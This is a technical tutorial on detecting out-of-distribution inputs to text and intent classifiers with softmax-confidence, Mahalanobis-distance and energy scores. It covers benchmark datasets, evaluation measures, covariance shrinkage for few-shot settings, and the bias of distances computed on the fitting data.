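# Detecting out-of-distribution text with Mahalanobis distance and energy scores on language-model embeddings

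## The problem, the classifier, the datasets and the measures

A text classifier assigns every input one label from a fixed list. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means spotting inputs unlike the classifier's training data, most often because no label fits them. A system that spots such an input can decline to answer, ask the user to rephrase, or hand the case to a person.

Banking chatbots and voice assistants use an intent classifier to map the user's words to one of the actions they support (an *intent*), then carry out that action. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a personal-finance assistant that correctly answers a request for an account balance. When the user then asks for something the assistant does not support, the classifier still picks a known intent, and the assistant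 gives an unrelated reply. Few users know exactly what an assistant can do, so such requests are bound to arrive. High accuracy on supported requests does little to prevent these errors. Larson and colleagues trained a BERT classifier that labelled 96% of supported requests correctly, but rejecting requests whose top probability fell below a cut-off caught only about half of the unsupported ones.

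Collecting unsupported requests and training on them as one more class helps, but Gangal, Arora and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection*, give two reasons not to rely on it. First, unsupported requests are open-ended (they can include slang, rhetorical questions or two languages in one sentence), so a limited sample cannot cover them. Second, as a product gains users and intents, so does its in-distribution (ID) data, meaning data from the same source and set of labels as the task's training data, and the OOD collection would have to grow with it. Mahalanobis distance and the energy score can both be used without OOD examples.

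### From a text to class probabilities

Most classifiers in this literature consist of a pretrained transformer encoder with an output layer added. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, pretrained such an encoder on unlabelled text and found that adding a single output layer was enough to make it a strong classifier. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), which covers fast decision models, still describes the same design.

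A tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adds a special marker token at the front. The encoder passes the tokens through a stack of layers. In each layer, every token's vector becomes a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens, so by the last layer each vector reflects the whole sentence.

The encoder produces one vector per token, but the classifier needs one per text, so a pooling step reduces the token vectors to one. The common choice is the final vector of the marker token at the front. *DefSent* (2021) lists the mean over all tokens and the coordinate-by-coordinate maximum as the alternatives. The first token and the mean perform similarly. In *Sentence-BERT* (2019), the mean scored about one point higher on sentence similarity. Casanueva, Temčinas and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders*, also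 found the mean slightly better for a frozen BERT (one used as pretrained), but they used the first token when they fine-tuned the encoder on the task. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, compared the two for OOD detection and got almost identical results.

The pooled vector is the embedding, $h$. For RoBERTa-base, a model of BERT's design with more varied pretraining data, it has 768 coordinates. A linear layer turns it into one raw output per class, the logits $z$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

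$$z = Wh + b, \qquad p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With 50 intents, $W$ has 50 rows and 768 columns. Of the OOD scores, Mahalanobis distance uses this pipeline's embedding, the energy score uses its logits, and the baseline described next uses its probabilities.

"The embedding" can refer to either of two vectors in RoBERTa, because its standard classification head has a dense layer between the encoder and the last linear layer. Uppaal and colleagues used the vector before that dense layer, which worked better for detecting OOD inputs than the vector after it on every pair of different corpora. Reproducing a published number requires knowing which of the two vectors was used.

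### The baseline, and why a softmax can be confident about anything

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the simplest detector: look at the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the highest class probability, and suspect the input if it is low. As an OOD score it reads

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = 1 - \max_c p_c(x).$$

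The weakness comes from the softmax, whose probabilities sum to one over the known classes and so leave none for "none of these". The exponential also magnifies small differences between logits. Tripling logits of 2, 1 and 0 raises the top class's probability from 0.67 to 0.95, although the ranking of the classes is the same and the input need not be any more familiar. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the average top probability was 91%.

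Text classifiers have the same trouble for a more ordinary reason. They are trained to tell the known classes apart, and they may need only a few cues to do so, even when the input belongs to none of those classes. In *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021) held out an intent about when a bill is due and trained RoBERTa on other intents, including one about the bill's balance. They then masked the five words that the two intents most often share. This left little more than "to", "what day" and "my water" in one due-date question, but the model still labelled it as a balance request with a probability of 0.84.

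*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) gives a theoretical analysis of networks whose output is piecewise linear in the input. Far enough out in a given direction, the logits of such a network change linearly, so the gap between the top logit and the rest almost always grows without limit, and the softmax probability of the top class approaches 1. This result applies to text models only by analogy, because BERT-type encoders contain attention and normalisation layers, which are not piecewise linear.

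MSP is still useful despite this, because a detector only has to rank inputs, and the probabilities need not be accurate for that. In the digit experiment, a randomly chosen digit had a higher top probability than a randomly chosen patch of noise about 90% of the time. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes MSP as a baseline "nontrivial to surpass", and the papers on Mahalanobis and energy scores routinely report it alongside their own methods.

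### What counts as out-of-distribution

Whether a text is ID or OOD depends on the task's dataset, not on the encoder's pretraining text, as Uppaal and colleagues state explicitly. A film review is OOD for a classifier of newsgroup posts, even if RoBERTa was pretrained on many film reviews.

Arora, Huang and He, in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021), distinguish two ways an input can depart from the task's data. In *semantic shift*, the input's label is outside the known set, as when somebody asks a flight-booking system about meal vouchers. In *background shift*, the domain or style changes but the labels stay the same, as when a sentiment classifier trained on film reviews receives book reviews. The distinction matters in practice because the two main families of detectors they tested behaved differently on the two shifts across 14 pairs of datasets.

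Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag background shift. Zhou, Liu and Chen (2021), in *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers*, count only semantic shift as OOD, because a classifier can still correctly label a text from an unfamiliar source. Uppaal and colleagues also count background shift, and use film-review snippets from SST-2 as OOD for a classifier trained on full-length reviews from IMDB. Both positions are reasonable, but they lead to different evaluations. If a detector rejects a book review that the classifier could have labelled correctly, that is a success under the broader definition and a false alarm under the narrower one. From here on, OOD covers both shifts.

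OOD inputs also differ in how far they are from the in-distribution data. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a bank's assistant. A request for a banking service it lacks is near-OOD, because it comes from the same domain but has a new label, while a request for an online TV show is far-OOD, because it comes from another domain. They call near-OOD requests "ID-OOS", where ID stands for in-domain, not in-distribution. Near-OOD requests are harder to detect. With their BERT-type classifiers, the top probabilities for near-OOD requests overlapped with those for supported requests much more than the top probabilities for far-OOD requests did.

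The same query can be near for one classifier and far for another. Zhang and colleagues checked 100 out-of-scope queries from CLINC150, a general-assistant dataset, and found that four related to banking and none to credit cards. Those queries are an easy test for a banking assistant, but many of them are close to something supported by the full assistant, which covers ten domains.

### The datasets

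Six datasets supply most of the evidence on these scores, and they differ chiefly in where the OOD inputs come from.

| Dataset | Known classes | Texts (train / validation / test) | OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 150 intents in 10 domains | 15,000 / 3,000 / 4,500 | 1,200 out-of-scope queries, 1,000 of them for testing |
| ROSTD | 12 intents, or 3 after merging | 30,521 / 4,181 / 8,621 | about 4,590 sentences written to be OOD |
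| SNIPS | 7 intents before hold-out | 13,084 / 700 / 700 | held-out intents |
| Banking77 | 77 intents before hold-out | 13,083 in all | held-out intents, or queries from CLINC150 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 20 topics | 11,314 / 2,000 / 5,532 | other corpora |
| NewsCategory | 41 news categories before the split | 64,856 / 4,053 / 17,968 after resampling | held-out categories |

Larson and colleagues built CLINC150 with paid crowd workers. Each intent has 100 training, 20 validation and 30 test queries, and all the ID queries by one worker are in the same split, which keeps near-copies of training queries out of the test set. Some of the out-of-scope queries were written for a supported intent but matched none. Others came from prompts on topics found on Quora, Wikipedia and similar sites. Typical examples are "how are my sports teams doing" and "create a contact labeled mom". Only about 69% of the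 queries that workers were asked to write as out-of-scope actually were, and some errors remained after checking. In *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) found a plain request for today's weather forecast among the out-of-scope queries. Weather is one of the 150 intents, so a detector that correctly accepts this query is marked wrong.

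ROSTD, by Gangal and colleagues, adds out-of-distribution sentences to an existing dataset of requests about topics such as alarms and the weather. The writers saw five examples of each known intent, could ask for more, and had to produce sensible English sentences that fitted none of these intents. Two new annotators judged each sentence, and a third settled disagreements. The sentences range from commands ("fix a pot of coffee") to questions of taste ("What color goes well with navy blue?"), and most are quite unlike the requests in the original dataset.

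SNIPS has no OOD queries, so researchers remove whole intents from training and treat the queries with those intents as OOD. They usually keep intents that cover at least 75% of the training data and average the results over several random choices of which intents to remove. The choice matters a lot because SNIPS has only seven intents. Podolskiy and colleagues report that scores drop sharply when a split separates two easily confused intents, such as the searches for film screenings and for creative works, and they attribute the high variance of results on SNIPS to this.

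Casanueva and colleagues built Banking77 in response to datasets that spread coarse intents over many domains. All its queries come from bank customers, and its intents are so fine-grained that "Could you assist me in finding my lost card?" and "I found my lost card. Am I still able to use it?" belong to different ones. Zhang and colleagues made it an OOD benchmark by holding out 27 of the 77 intents at random as near-OOD and using CLINC150's out-of-scope queries as far-OOD. This is probably the closest public benchmark to what a deployed banking assistant faces.

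The topic datasets provide the two extremes of difficulty. Uppaal and colleagues trained on 20 Newsgroups, which contains posts to online discussion groups, and drew OOD texts from seven other corpora: film reviews (two sets), sentence pairs for testing logical inference (two sets), image captions, news, and CLINC150's out-of-scope queries. These are all far-OOD and differ from newsgroup posts in length and format as well as topic, so a high score on them is little evidence of how well a method detects subtler cases. Hendrycks and Gimpel had earlier split the same dataset by topic, with 15 newsgroups known and 5 held out, which is a much harder test.

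NewsCategory, a collection from the news site HuffPost, serves as a near-OOD test. Arora and colleagues used its five largest categories as ID and the other 36 as OOD. Uppaal and colleagues split the categories differently because some are near-duplicates, such as "Arts" and "Arts & Culture". They put each group of near-duplicates entirely in ID or entirely in OOD, and resampled the texts to even out the category sizes.

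CLINC150 and Banking77 remain in use, but test set-ups differ between papers, so results from the following three should not be ranked together. *Agentic Clustering* (2026) keeps the original 4,500 ID and 1,000 out-of-scope test queries. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection* (2026) re-splits both datasets 6:1:3. *Improved Out-of-Scope Intent Classification with Dual Encoding and Threshold-based Re-Classification* (2024) treats only 25%, 50% or 75% of the intents as known and puts all 1,200 out-of-scope queries in the test set.

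### The measures

Suppose a detector gives five ID inputs the scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8, and five OOD inputs the scores 5, 6, 7, 9 and 10, where higher means more likely OOD.

AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the share of OOD inputs caught against the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged, as the threshold moves. It equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input. In the example, the OOD input scores higher in 22 of the 25 pairs (the ID input at 8 scores higher than the OOD inputs at 5, 6 and 7), so AUROC is 22/25, or 0.88. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

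FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. With only five ID inputs, accepting at least 95% means accepting all of them, including the one that scores 8. The OOD inputs at 5, 6 and 7 are then accepted too, so FPR95 is 60%. Without the unusual ID input at 8, both measures would be perfect.

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) averages precision, the share of flagged inputs that are OOD, over the points where the threshold drops far enough to catch another OOD input. In the example, precision at the five catches is 1, 1, 3/4, 4/5 and 5/6, which averages to 0.877. Unlike the other two measures, AUPR depends on the ratio of OOD to ID inputs. If each ID input appeared ten times in the test set, AUROC and FPR95 would not change, but AUPR would fall to 0.57. Gangal and colleagues describe AUPR as insensitive to class imbalance, but Hendrycks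 and Gimpel state the opposite, which this calculation confirms. A random detector's AUPR is roughly the share of positives in the test set, which is about 0.18 for CLINC150's standard test set with OOD as the positive class.

Papers on intent classification often report accuracy on supported requests and recall on unsupported ones instead, both at one fixed threshold. Those figures depend on how the authors chose the threshold. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, tuned the threshold on a development set that contained OOD queries, which a team with only ID data could not do.

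Published AUPR and FPR95 values depend on which class a paper treats as positive, though AUROC does not. In the toy example, swapping the classes changes AUPR from 0.877 to 0.925. With OOD as positive, FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95% of OOD inputs, and its value in the toy example drops from 60% to 20%. Gangal and colleagues treat OOD as positive, Uppaal and colleagues treat ID as positive, and Podolskiy and colleagues report both. For one of their weaker baselines on CLINC150, an older recurrent network with MSP, the two versions are 31% and 51%. Gangal and colleagues also word their definition of FPR95 as the fraction of *flagged* inputs that are ID, which is a different quantity (1/6 in the toy example). From here on, FPR95 means the share of OOD inputs accepted when 95% of ID inputs are accepted, and AUPR takes OOD as the positive class unless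 the text says otherwise.

The sign of the score is another source of error. Uppaal and colleagues define their scores so that high means ID, but their printed formula for Mahalanobis distance lacks the minus sign this requires. In Zhou and colleagues' text, high means OOD, but their Mahalanobis formula has a minus sign it should not have. Anyone who codes either formula as printed and follows the surrounding text gets a detector that rejects ID inputs and accepts OOD ones. From here on, a higher score always means more likely OOD. A reversed sign turns an AUROC of 0.95 into 0.05, so a value far below 0.5 is a reason to check the sign before blaming the method.

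## Fitting a Mahalanobis detector, with many or few examples

The Mahalanobis score is the distance from a text's embedding to the nearest training class, scaled so that differences count for more in directions where the training embeddings vary less. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) adapted this old statistical distance into an OOD score for neural classifiers and tested it on images. The basic procedure needs only embeddings and class labels, so it can also be applied to text.

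### The procedure

1. Run all $N$ training texts through the encoder. Keep each embedding $h_i$ and its label $y_i$.

2. Average the embeddings of each class $c$, which has $N_c$ examples:
$$\hat\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} h_i$$

3. Subtract from every embedding the mean of its own class, and pool the results into one covariance matrix:
$$\hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (h_i-\hat\mu_{y_i})(h_i-\hat\mu_{y_i})^\top$$

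4. Invert $\hat\Sigma$.

5. For a new text with embedding $h$, compute the squared distance to every class mean and take the smallest:
$$s_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \min_c\,(h-\hat\mu_c)^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}(h-\hat\mu_c)$$

A two-dimensional example shows the effect of the covariance. Class A has training embeddings at (−2, 0.5), (2, 0.5), (−2, −0.5) and (2, −0.5), and class B has the same pattern ten units to the right. The class means are (0, 0) and (10, 0). The pooled covariance has variances of 4 and 0.25 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A new embedding at (3, 0) scores 3²/4 = 2.25, while one at (0, 1.5) scores 1.5²/0.25 = 9. The second is half as far from class A's mean in Euclidean distance, but it is more suspicious because no training embedding is more than 0.5 from its class mean in the second coordinate.

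The off-diagonal entries account for correlations between coordinates. If two coordinates normally rise and fall together, an embedding with one high and the other low gets a large distance, even when each value is ordinary by itself. *ReMaD* (2026) equivalently describes Mahalanobis distance as the Euclidean distance after a "whitening" transform, which makes the coordinates uncorrelated with variance one.

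Lee and colleagues got their best-known results by adding two steps to this procedure. They changed each image slightly in the direction that reduced its distance, and they combined the scores of several layers in a weighted sum. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), with house numbers from the SVHN dataset as OOD inputs, the plain Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of 93.9%, against 89.9% for MSP. The two steps raised the Mahalanobis AUROC to 99.1%, but Lee and colleagues tuned them on a validation set that included 1,000 OOD images, so 93.9% is the better guide to a detector fitted only on ID data.

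Xu, He and colleagues (2020), in *A Deep Generative Distance-Based Classifier for Out-of-Domain Detection with Mahalanobis Space*, were early to apply the Mahalanobis score to intents. Their encoder was a recurrent network with 128-dimensional hidden states rather than a transformer. They treated 25%, 50% or 75% of the intents as known on four datasets: SNIPS, ATIS (flight queries) and two versions of CLINC150. They measured F1, which combines precision and recall, on the unknown intents. Mahalanobis distance beat Euclidean distance to the class means in ten of the twelve settings, by 0.2 to 3.6 points. It did worse in the other two, both on ATIS, by 1.6 and 2.6 points. In these tests, the class means accounted for most of the detector's performance, and the covariance usually added a little.

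### Why the classes share one covariance

Each class could have its own covariance matrix, but few text datasets have enough examples for that. CLINC150 has 100 training queries per intent, far too few to estimate how 768 coordinates vary together. Pooling all 150 intents gives 15,000 queries for estimating a single shared matrix.

Sharing a covariance matrix also keeps distances to different classes comparable. If the embeddings of a class follow a Gaussian distribution, their log density is a constant minus half the sum of the squared distance and the log-determinant of the covariance matrix. With a shared matrix, the determinant is the same for every class, so the class at the smallest distance also has the highest density. With separate matrices, a widely spread class would give small distances over a large region, and the score would need the determinant term to correct for this.

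Lee and colleagues add a theoretical argument. Suppose each class is Gaussian with mean $\mu_c$, shared covariance $\Sigma$ and prior probability $\pi_c$. Bayes' rule then gives

$$p(c\mid h)=\frac{\exp\left(\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}h-\tfrac12\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c+\log\pi_c\right)}{\sum_j\exp\left(\mu_j^\top\Sigma^{-1}h-\tfrac12\mu_j^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_j+\log\pi_j\right)}.$$

The quadratic term $-\tfrac12 h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h$ occurs in every class's density and cancels. This leaves a linear layer followed by a softmax, the same form as the output layer of an ordinary classifier. Lee and colleagues suggest that the embeddings of a softmax classifier might therefore be Gaussian too.

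That step is weak because many non-Gaussian classes also lead to a softmax, not just Gaussian classes with a shared covariance. The paper's supporting experiment found that assigning each image to the class at the smallest Mahalanobis distance was about as accurate as the softmax classifier. This is good evidence that the classes are well separated, but it has little bearing on their outer edges, where a detector has to set its threshold. The derivation is more useful for explaining what the distance adds to the softmax. The Mahalanobis score keeps the term that cancels in the softmax, and that term depends on how extreme the embedding is.

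A shared covariance matrix is not always the best choice, even with plenty of data. *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance* (Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc, 2022) compared a shared matrix, one matrix per class, diagonal matrices and plain Euclidean distance on image embeddings, and none was best in every test. Its CIFAR-10 network had 5,000 training images per class. With the similar CIFAR-100 photographs as OOD, AUROC was 78% for the shared matrix, 86% for separate matrices and 87% for Euclidean distance. With house numbers as OOD, it was 91%, 89% and 93% respectively. Euclidean distance to the class means takes little extra computation, so it is a useful check on whether the covariance is helping.

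### Storage, speed and new classes

A fitted detector consists of $C$ class means and a $d\times d$ matrix, or $C+d$ vectors of length $d$ in total. For CLINC150 and RoBERTa-base, the detector stores 918 vectors of 768 numbers, which take 2.8 megabytes in single precision. The training texts are not needed after fitting and can be deleted.

Applying the formula directly takes one matrix-vector product per class, or about 88 million multiplications per text with 150 classes. Whitening the class means in advance, and each new embedding once when it arrives, reduces this to a single matrix-vector product and 150 Euclidean distances, or about 0.7 million multiplications. The encoder takes much more computation than either method.

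Lee and colleagues also show how to add a class without retraining the encoder. They compute the new class's mean and covariance, then mix that covariance into the shared one with weight $1/(C+1)$. This matches step 3 only if all classes have the same number of examples, so weighting by the counts is better when they don't. The update suits an assistant that gains intents over time, as long as the existing encoder separates the new intent from the old ones.

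### Why few examples break the fit

A team building a new assistant may have only five or ten examples per intent. That can be enough to estimate usable class means, but the covariance matrix is much larger. At $d=768$ it has 295,296 free entries, made up of 768 variances and 294,528 covariances.

The rank of the estimated covariance matrix is the number of independent directions in which it has any variance. It cannot exceed the number of examples, $N$, and subtracting the means of the $C$ classes lowers the limit to $N-C$. Five examples for each of ROSTD's 12 intents give 60 embeddings, so the rank is at most 48. The estimated variance is zero in the other 720 directions, so the matrix is singular, meaning it has no inverse. Full rank requires at least 86 classes with ten examples each, or at least eight classes with 100 examples each.

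A covariance estimate can be invertible and still be poor. Ledoit and Wolf (2004), in *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices*, analyse the eigenvalues of the covariance, which are the variances along its principal directions. The sample eigenvalues are more spread out than the true ones, with the largest too large and the smallest too small. Inverting the matrix gives too much weight to directions whose variance is underestimated, so the directions with the worst estimates can dominate the distance. The severity of this problem depends on the ratio of examples to dimensions. Ledoit and Wolf compare estimating the covariance of 100 variables from 200 observations to estimating a single variance from two observations.

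A Mahalanobis detector is most likely to fail when the number of examples is close to the number of dimensions, because the smallest estimated variances are then nearly zero. Maciejewski and colleagues simulated two Gaussian classes in 2,000 dimensions with 1,000 training points each. Mahalanobis distance with a shared covariance detected OOD points no better than chance. The local outlier factor, which compares the density around a point with that around its neighbours and needs no covariance estimate, stayed above 80% AUROC. With 10,000 points per class, the gap between the methods narrowed.

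Experiments with real images support the same conclusion, though less clearly. Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, compared detectors on 16 pairs of image datasets. Mahalanobis distance beat MSP on 14 pairs with the full training sets, but on only seven with a tenth of the data. They attribute the drop to the covariance estimate, but a tenth of CIFAR-10 is still 5,000 images, roughly ten times the 512 dimensions of the kind of network they used. They also trained the networks on the reduced data, so poorer embeddings may account for part of the drop. By contrast, Lee and colleagues had reported that their detector still performed well with small training sets. To separate the two causes, an experiment must keep the encoder fixed and change only the covariance, as the main few-shot study on intents did.

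### Four ways to handle a poor covariance

The plain estimate $\hat\Sigma$ from step 3 is the *maximum likelihood* estimate. If it has no inverse, the usual substitute is the **pseudoinverse**. With eigenvalues $\lambda_j$ and eigenvectors $v_j$ of $\hat\Sigma$, it is

$$\hat\Sigma^{+}=\sum_{j:\,\lambda_j>0}\frac{1}{\lambda_j}\,v_jv_j^\top .$$

For an invertible matrix, this equals the ordinary inverse. For a singular one, it gives zero weight to every direction without training variance, so the detector ignores any departure in those directions. Suppose the earlier example had only the two upper points of each class. The variances would then be 4 and 0, and the mean of class A would be (0, 0.5). The embedding at (0, 1.5), which scored 9 before, would now score 0, the same as a typical input, and so would an embedding at (0, 1000).

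The pseudoinverse raises no error when this happens, so the problem is easy to miss. AWS Fortuna's *Source code for fortuna.ood_detection.mahalanobis* uses it by default. Software also needs a tolerance below which eigenvalues count as zero, and the choice of tolerance can change the scores. *ReMaD* discards more of the small eigenvalues because dividing by them magnifies noise. This reduces the error from unreliable directions but leaves even more directions with no weight.

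The **diagonal** estimator keeps the variances and sets every covariance to zero:

$$\hat\Sigma_{\text{diag}}=\operatorname{diag}(\hat\Sigma)$$

A diagonal covariance matrix has 768 entries to estimate instead of 295,296, and it is invertible as long as every coordinate varies, but it ignores all correlations between coordinates.

**Fixed shrinkage** mixes the estimate with a multiple of the identity matrix $I$:

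$$\hat\Sigma_{\alpha}=(1-\alpha)\,\hat\Sigma+\alpha\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\hat\Sigma)}{d}\,I,\qquad 0<\alpha<1$$

The trace divided by $d$ is the average eigenvalue, so shrinkage pulls every eigenvalue towards the average. With $\alpha=0.1$, no eigenvalue can fall below a tenth of that average. In the two-point example, the variances 4 and 0 become 3.8 and 0.2. The embedding at (0, 1.5) now scores 5 and the one at (3, 0) scores 3.6, which restores the ranking from the full data.

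**Ledoit-Wolf** shrinkage uses the same formula but computes $\alpha$ from the data. With $r_i=h_i-\hat\mu_{y_i}$ for the centred embeddings, $m=\operatorname{tr}(\hat\Sigma)/d$, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert^2$ for the sum of squared entries, the weight is

$$\hat\alpha=\min\left(1,\ \frac{\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_i\lVert r_ir_i^\top-\hat\Sigma\rVert^2}{\lVert\hat\Sigma-mI\rVert^2}\right).$$

The numerator estimates the sampling error of $\hat\Sigma$, and the denominator measures how far $\hat\Sigma$ is from having equal variance in all directions. Shrinkage therefore increases with sampling error and decreases as the variances become more uneven. Ledoit and Wolf prove that, as the numbers of examples and dimensions grow together, no other mixture of $\hat\Sigma$ and the identity has a lower expected squared error. The shrunk estimate is also invertible when there are fewer examples than dimensions. The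 theorem does not guarantee the best AUROC, because it concerns error in the covariance, while a detector uses the inverse.

*Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) applies Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage to a shared covariance of image features. A library routine for this shrinkage needs embeddings with their class means already subtracted, because raw embeddings would add the differences between classes to the covariance.

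### What the corrections achieve on intents

Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, tested these estimators with five and ten examples per intent. Their comparisons don't include methods developed after 2023.

To isolate the effect of the covariance, they first fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on five examples for each of ROSTD's 12 intents, then varied only the number of embeddings used to estimate the covariance. With 60 embeddings, AUROC was 85.0% and FPR95 was 75%. With all of the roughly 30,000 training embeddings, the same encoder reached an AUROC of 98.9% and an FPR95 of 5%. Podolskiy and colleagues report an AUROC of 99.8% from fine-tuning the encoder and fitting the detector on the full dataset. Sixty examples were therefore nearly enough to train the encoder for this task but far too few to estimate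 the covariance.

Most of the gain came with the first 400 embeddings. A covariance from 400 embeddings is still singular at 768 dimensions, so the detector did not need a true inverse on this dataset. ROSTD is an easy test, because most of its OOD sentences are quite unlike the known requests. In simulations by Maciejewski and colleagues, OOD data far enough from the in-distribution data was also detectable despite a poor fit.

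A new assistant has no pool of 30,000 labelled examples, so Talur and colleagues fitted everything in their main experiment on the few-shot data. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base for 45 epochs, fixed $\alpha$ at 0.1, and repeated each test 20 times with a newly drawn training set. The coarse version of ROSTD merges its intents into three, and for SNIPS they drew five known intents at random in each repeat. The table gives the mean AUROC in percent, with energy and MSP computed from the same classifier's outputs.

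| Dataset | Examples per intent | Examples in total | Maximum likelihood | Shrinkage | Energy | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, 12 intents | 5 | 60 | 85.1 | 94.4 | 93.9 | 92.1 |
| ROSTD, 3 intents | 5 | 15 | 71.4 | 94.9 | 93.4 | 93.0 |
| SNIPS, 5 intents | 5 | 25 | 76.6 | 90.2 | 88.9 | 89.3 |
| CLINC150 | 5 | 750 | 94.3 | 94.8 | 95.0 | 94.1 |
| ROSTD, 12 intents | 10 | 120 | 94.4 | 97.4 | 97.0 | 95.3 |
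| ROSTD, 3 intents | 10 | 30 | 87.2 | 96.5 | 95.4 | 94.6 |
| SNIPS, 5 intents | 10 | 50 | 85.3 | 90.7 | 89.8 | 89.3 |
| CLINC150 | 10 | 1,500 | 96.1 | 96.1 | 96.0 | 95.3 |

On ROSTD and SNIPS, Mahalanobis distance without shrinkage of the covariance did worse than the MSP baseline. Shrinkage improved results by 9 to 24 points with five examples per intent and by 3 to 9 points with ten. On ROSTD with three intents and five examples per intent, a detector that caught 95% of OOD inputs also wrongly flagged 66% of ID inputs without shrinkage and 16% with it.

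The advantage over the energy score is much less certain. It was at most 1.5 points, while individual results on ROSTD and SNIPS with five examples typically varied by about 3 to 6 points between repeats. On CLINC150 with five examples, the energy score was slightly ahead. Shrinkage makes Mahalanobis distance competitive when there are few examples, but these results do not show that it is better than the energy score.

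The choice among the corrections matters little. Fixed shrinkage and Ledoit-Wolf never differed by more than 0.1 points. The diagonal estimator stayed within 0.6 points of fixed shrinkage and was marginally better on SNIPS with five examples. With so few examples, the data contain little usable information about correlations, so discarding them does little harm. On CLINC150 with ten examples, the diagonal estimator did slightly worse than the uncorrected one (95.7% against 96.1%), which suggests that the correlations had become useful.

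The gain from shrinkage disappeared on CLINC150 with ten examples per intent because pooling over 150 intents gives 1,500 embeddings, almost twice the number of dimensions. The plain covariance is invertible in that case, and it scored 96.07% against 96.05% for shrinkage. With five examples per intent, the 750 embeddings left the matrix singular, but the plain estimate scored only half a point lower than shrinkage. Omitting shrinkage thus seems to hurt less on real text embeddings than on simulated Gaussian data when the number of examples is close to the number of dimensions. The total number of examples is a better guide to whether the covariance needs correcting than the number per class.

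Talur and colleagues also varied the number of CLINC150 intents while keeping ten examples for each. Shrinkage had a large advantage with few intents, but the two estimators converged as more intents improved the covariance estimate. Detection also became harder with more intents, because the known classes fill more of the space and an OOD query is more likely to fall near one of them. Going from 3 to 20 intents cut the distance from an OOD query to the nearest class mean by 20%, and using all 150 cut the average Euclidean distance by 37%.

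The covariance formula that Talur and colleagues print subtracts the overall mean of the embeddings, while step 3 above subtracts each class's own mean. A matrix computed from their formula as printed also includes the spread between classes, so its distances will not match those from Lee and colleagues' procedure.

### Why distances on the fitting data are too small

The detector fits its means and covariance to the training embeddings, so those embeddings lie closer to the fitted classes than new ID texts do. The average over the fitting data follows directly from the formulas. With the centred embeddings $r_i$ again, and an invertible $\hat\Sigma$,

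$$\frac1N\sum_i r_i^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}r_i=\operatorname{tr}\left(\hat\Sigma^{-1}\,\frac1N\sum_i r_ir_i^\top\right)=\operatorname{tr}(I)=d.$$

For RoBERTa-base, the mean squared distance from each fitting text to its own class is exactly 768, regardless of which texts are used or how few there are. In the two-dimensional example the mean is 2, and each of the eight training points has a squared distance of 2²/4 + 0.5²/0.25 = 2.

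For new ID texts the average depends on the amount of data. Assume Gaussian classes with a shared covariance and $n$ training examples each. The estimated class mean has an error of its own, which multiplies the expected distance by $1+1/n$. The inverse of the estimated covariance is also too large on average, by a factor of $N/(N-C-d-1)$. Together these give

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(h-\hat\mu_c)^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}(h-\hat\mu_c)\right]=d\left(1+\frac1n\right)\frac{N}{N-C-d-1}.$$

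With 15,000 examples in 150 classes, as in the full CLINC150 training set, the result is about 826. With 1,500 examples in 150 classes, it is about 2,180, nearly three times the average on the fitting data. With 900 examples in 90 classes, where the covariance is barely invertible, it is about 18,500.

Simulations by Maciejewski and colleagues show the same effect. For a single Gaussian class in 2,000 dimensions with 5,000 training points, the formula predicts an average squared distance of about 3,340 on new ID data, against 2,000 on the fitting data. In their simulations, an OOD point had to lie more than 62 units from the fitted mean (3,844 squared) to stand out from new ID points. With 20,000 training points, 50 units (2,500 squared) were enough.

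The plain covariance can still have a good AUROC on ten-example CLINC150 because the factor $N/(N-C-d-1)$ inflates the expected distances of ID and OOD inputs alike, and AUROC depends only on how the two groups rank against each other. But a threshold depends on the distances themselves, so one taken from the fitting data is on the wrong scale.

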